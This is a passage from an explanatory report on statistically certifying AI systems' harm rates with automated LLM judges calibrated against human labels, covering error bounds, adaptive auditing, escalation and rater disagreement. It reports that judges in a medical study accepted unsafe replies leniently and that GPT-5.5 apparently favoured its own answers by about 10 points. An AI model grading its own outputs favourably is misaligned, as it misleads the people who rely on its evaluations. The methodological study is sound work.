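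Feng and colleagues illustrate the test with a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. Suppose people find 20 harmful outputs among the 100, and the judge flags 18 of those and 8 of the 80 harmless ones. The judge's estimated sensitivity is then 90% and its estimated false alarm rate is 10%, so it should flag 30% of the outputs from a system at the limit. The allowance for error lowers the passing mark from 30% to 25.0%.

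A system whose true failure rate is 18.7% would reach that mark half the time. With the 100 human labels alone, that rate would have to be 17.9%, so adding 10,000 judge labels raises it by less than one percentage point. If the project knew the judge's error rates exactly, a system at 24.1% would pass half the time. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate those error rates the "oracle gap". More judge labels can't close it, because it comes from the small calibration set.

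They also derive when the test beats human labels alone. Let TPR be the judge's sensitivity, FPR its false alarm rate, α the limit and R the system's true failure rate. For large samples, the judge helps if

(TPR − FPR)² > [α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/R + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − R)] / (R(1 − R))

In the example, with R at 20%, the left side is 0.64 and the right side is 0.57, so the judge barely helps. With a limit of 1 in 1,000 and a system at half that rate, a judge with 70% sensitivity and 99% specificity gives 0.48 on the left and about 21 on the right, so it doesn't help. Even a judge that never raised a false alarm would need a sensitivity above 80% to help. A judge with 90% sensitivity could wrongly flag at most about one in 4,400 harmless outputs and still help.

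In Feng and colleagues' experiments, prediction-powered inference usually certified more of the safe systems than their own test did. They accept the lower rate because their test shows which of the judge's errors is causing the problem. They also warn against using the same human labels to choose a judge and to measure its error rates, since the chosen judge may have scored best by chance.

### Too few harmful examples to calibrate on

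*Noisy but Valid* claims in its abstract to control false certificates in finite samples, but its theorem only limits their probability to 5% plus an error term. This term shrinks with the square root of the numbers of judge labels, harmless calibration examples and harmful calibration examples. When harm is rare, a random calibration set contains very few harmful examples, so the error term can be large.

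| Outputs people label | Harmful, at 10% prevalence | At 1% | At 0.1% | Chance of none at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | under 0.01% |

At a prevalence of 0.1%, people would have to label about 30,000 random outputs to find 30 harmful ones for calibrating an automated judge. But 2,995 human labels are enough to certify a limit of 1 in 1,000 without a judge, provided none of the outputs is labelled harmful. A project that can label enough random outputs to calibrate its judge therefore doesn't need the judge to certify that limit.

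A calibration set with only a few harmful outputs can also make the judge look perfect. If the judge's true sensitivity is 0.7 and the set contains three harmful outputs, the judge catches all three 34% of the time. Its estimated sensitivity is then 100%, and the formula for the passing mark assigns that estimate zero uncertainty.

One of the paper's own examples shows a similar failure. A small language model misclassified 41% of the tweets in a hate speech dataset, so it should have failed under a limit of 30%. In the calibration set of 25 tweets, the judge flagged all 8 errors but also 9 of the 17 correct answers. Under the paper's formula, this meant the model would pass if the judge flagged less than about 53% of the larger sample. The judge flagged 44.7%, so the test certified the model. The 25 tweets had overstated the judge's false alarm rate, so the test discounted too many of its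 flags as false alarms.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may fail for rare events and suggest exact binomial bounds instead. They also test a remedy that uses prior knowledge, such as a minimum for the judge's sensitivity. This brings the test closer to the ideal one, but a wrong minimum can invalidate the result. Planted outputs are an easy way to get more examples of known kinds of harm.

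### Choosing which output a person labels next

A project can also use the judge to decide which outputs people should label. Kim finds that reviewing more outputs where the judge is less reliable reduces the number of reviews needed by up to 12.9%, assuming that human ratings vary equally in every group. When harm is rare, ratings vary far more among flagged outputs, and the reduction can be larger. For example, a project that wants to estimate a failure rate of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.02 percentage points needs about 25,000 human labels if it chooses outputs at random. With a judge that has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.99, it needs about 9,900 if 13% of the labels go to the 1% of outputs that the judge flags.

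Such uneven sampling would bias a simple average, so the project has to weight each label by how unlikely it was to be collected. Say the judge gives an output a 2% probability of harm, and a person labels one in ten outputs of this kind. A skipped output counts as 0.02. A labelled one counts as

0.02 + (human label − 0.02) / 0.1

This is 9.82 if the person says "harmful" (1) and −0.18 if the person says "safe" (0). Averaged over whether the output is labelled or skipped, a harmful output counts as exactly 1 and a safe one as 0, however wrong the automated judge was.

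Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, apply this to outputs that arrive one at a time. Their method estimates the average human label. It uses earlier human labels to find where people's answers are hardest to predict and samples those outputs more often, while giving every output at least a set minimum chance of a human label. Its main interval is anytime-valid and exact, so the guarantee holds for samples of any size. A simpler version for a single analysis is only approximately valid. On data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, the method needed about 870 human labels for an interval 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method.

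Zhou and colleagues test whether a new version of a model is more accurate than the old one, less accurate, or equally accurate, within a tolerance. Their method runs several betting tests like the one for certification and limits the chance of a wrong decision no matter when labelling stops.

They also found that labelling outputs in proportion to the judge's uncertainty can backfire. Suppose the judge is 99% sure that only the new version answered a question correctly, so the project labels that question a tenth as often as the average one. If a person finds that only the old version was right, the result is nearly 2 below the judge's prediction, and the weighting multiplies that gap by ten, to nearly 20. Because a bet must never lose more than the whole stake, even in that case, the project can bet only about a tenth as much on every question as under uniform sampling. Evidence therefore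 accumulates slowly even if no such disagreement occurs.

Zhou and colleagues instead give each question a chance of being labelled that is at least proportional to how wrong the judge's prediction could be. Their method needed fewer labels than every competing method, both in simulations and on two sets of real questions. Sampling by uncertainty needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. In a safety test, the judge may confidently rate a harmful output as safe, so people must keep labelling plenty of the outputs it confidently rates as safe.

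*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for checking existing labels. Its main case is a set of 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, where conservation payments depend on the species labelled. Labelling cattle as a lion inflates the payment, while confusing two common species may barely affect it. The method therefore directs experts to large groups of records whose corrections could change the final score the most. It took a median of 603 expert reviews to estimate the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points, compared with 4,021 for an earlier anytime-valid method. A safety project could similarly give a missed harm far more weight than a false alarm.

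| Method | What it estimates or decides | Guarantee | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Average human label | Exact at any stopping time | 870 instead of 1,100 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Whether accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same | Limit on wrong decisions at any stopping time | Fewer than all competitors |
| Lin and colleagues | Share of wrong labels, or a score based on them, in one dataset | Exact at any stopping time | 603 instead of 4,021 |

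These savings are for intervals 10 and 4 points wide, and don't carry over to a limit of 1 in 1,000. An exact guarantee has to hold even if the judge passes every harmful output, so people must read about 3,000 of the passed outputs without finding any harm before the project can rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. Using a judge reduces that number only if the project assumes something about the judge's sensitivity. Lin and colleagues' guarantee also covers only the records in the dataset, so a project that audits its existing labels this way still has to allow for chance in any claim about future outputs.

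### Passing doubtful cases to a person

Many projects use the automated judge's verdict in clear cases and send the rest to people. *Trust or Escalate* (2025) shows how to set the dividing line. A cheap judge evaluates each case first, and the case goes to a stronger judge if the first one's confidence is too low. If the strongest judge's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict, and a project could ask a person.

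To measure confidence, the researchers show the judge examples of how different people answered earlier cases, have it imitate each person, and measure how much the imitations agree. This worked better than asking the judge how sure it was or using the probability it assigned to its answer, since both overstated its agreement with people. The researchers then use a set of human labels to choose how much confidence to require. The guarantee uses exact binomial bounds and covers the share of the judge's verdicts that match the human majority. With a target of 90% agreement on comparisons of summaries, the judges decided 56% of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 trials. These results come from models several generations old, but the method works with any judge.

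When harm is rare, a judge that passes every output would almost always agree with people, so a safety project would have to apply the bound to the "safe" verdicts alone, not to overall agreement. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those verdicts are wrong, people would again have to label about 3,000 of them and find no errors. Escalation also can't catch harm that the judge confidently overlooks, so people still have to check some of the confident verdicts.

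### Medical judges who were more lenient than clinicians

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) tested automated judges on a high-stakes medical task. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in each of 50 medical conversations and had four chatbots reply to each conversation. A safe reply should acknowledge that information is missing or ask for it. Models from the same four companies judged all 200 replies. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, a physician, labelled 50 of the replies without knowing which chatbot wrote them or what the judges had decided.

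The four automated judges each accepted between 66% and 84% of the 50 replies. One clinician accepted 52% and the other 70%. All four judges were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other.

For a safety project, the important figure is how many bad replies a judge accepts. GPT-5.5 accepted 17 of the 24 replies that the stricter clinician rejected and 9 of the 15 that the other clinician rejected. Its sensitivity, the share of bad replies it caught, was therefore 29% or 40%, depending on whose labels count as the truth. When a reply was accepted only if all four judges accepted it, sensitivity rose to 67% by either clinician's labels. The stricter clinician still rejected about a quarter of the 31 replies that all four judges accepted. Kohli's finding that models from different companies make many of the same mistakes would explain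 why a larger panel helps so little here.

GPT-5.5 also judged its own answers leniently. It rated 14% of them overconfident, while the other three judges put the figure at 30%. Part of this gap reflects its leniency towards every chatbot. After adjusting for that, the study estimates that GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers by about 10 percentage points, though with so few replies this could still be due to chance. A developer that uses one of its own models as the only judge should still expect outsiders to distrust the result.

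The study is small, with 50 replies to only 33 different prompts. Most of the prompts were cut off mid-word, and 14 were still answerable. These flaws probably don't explain the judges' leniency, because the gap between the judges and the majority of the human raters grew from 21 to 29 points on the clinical cases that really lacked necessary information.

### When the human labels miss harm

Every method in this section treats the human label as the truth, so correcting the judge's bias still leaves any bias in the human labels. In Afrasyab's data, GPT-5.5 rejected 16% of all 200 replies and also 16% of the 50 that people labelled. Because these two rates are equal, the prediction-powered correction simply returns the clinician's own failure rate on those 50 replies, which is 48% for the stricter clinician and 30% for the other.

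The two clinicians disagreed on 13 of the 50 replies, and correcting the judge cannot establish which clinician was right. Kim states the assumption openly, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that human disagreement on safety would require a model in which the truth is unknown. Zhou and colleagues allow for labels that vary by chance, but their guarantee then applies to the labels people happened to give.

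If people miss 30% of harmful outputs and never flag a harmless one, each guarantee still holds for the human labels but is weaker as a guarantee about harm.

| Method | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Prediction-powered inference, Gao and colleagues | A true rate of 0.143% appears as 0.1% |
| Feng and colleagues | The same, and the judge gets no blame for missing the same harms |
| Zhou and colleagues, applied to harm | A rise from 4% to 6.5% appears as 1.75 points and counts as "no change" under a tolerance of 2 |
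| Lin and colleagues | If 300 harmful outputs carry the label "safe", a full review corrects 210 of them |
| *Trust or Escalate* | The judge earns credit for agreeing that harmful outputs are safe |

An automated judge looks more accurate than it is when it misses the same harms that people miss. Suppose that, of 100 harmful outputs, people miss 30 that involve medicine. The judge misses the same 30 and catches 63 of the other 70. Its sensitivity is 90% measured against the human labels, but its true sensitivity is 63%. If the next version of the system produces mostly medical harms, both the judge and the people who check it will miss them.

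If the project knows what share of harmful outputs people miss, for instance by testing them with planted outputs, it can restore the guarantee by lowering the limit in proportion, as with the certificates that don't use a judge. People's false alarms raise every estimate, and correcting the judge doesn't remove this error.

### When to buy more than one judgement

The project uses a small set of human labels to correct a very large number of judge labels. Extra human judgements are worth far more on some outputs in that set than on others, although the number of judge labels that depend on the set seems a good reason to ask several people about every output in it.

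If one rater with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.99 labels 10,000 random outputs, 10 of them harmful, the rater will flag about 107, of which only 7 are harmful. A judge that catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, independently of the rater, will flag only about 7 of those 107, so its sensitivity measured against the rater's labels appears to be 7%.

Two more judgements on each of the 107 flagged outputs cost $43 at 20 cents per judgement. After a majority vote, about eight outputs are still labelled "harmful", six of them correctly, and the judge's apparent sensitivity rises to 69%. If an expert who makes no errors reviews all 107 instead, which takes about 18 hours, the estimate will be close to 90% on average, though it still rests on only seven cases. Extra judgements on flagged outputs are therefore well worth the money. The project needs to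 recheck every output the rater flagged, whether or not the judge agreed. Rechecking only the disagreements can only raise the judge's measured accuracy, which is the same bias as in Timm and colleagues' review.

Two more judgements on each of the 9,893 outputs that the rater passed would cost about $3,960 and could find 2.7 of the 3 harmful ones, or about $1,450 per harmful output. Labelling 10,000 new outputs once costs $2,000 and finds seven, or less than $290 each. Labelling new outputs is better value unless they are expensive to produce.

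If raters may be applying the policy differently, some outputs need a second rater, because more labels from the same rater can't reveal the difference. In Afrasyab's study, a failure rate measured from 50 replies had a margin of error of about 14 points either way from chance alone, and the gap between the two clinicians was 18 points. Labelling ten times as many replies with one clinician would have cut the margin to about 4 points without revealing the gap. A second clinician revealed it with only 50 extra judgements. It is enough for the second rater to label a random subsample that includes outputs the first rater passed.
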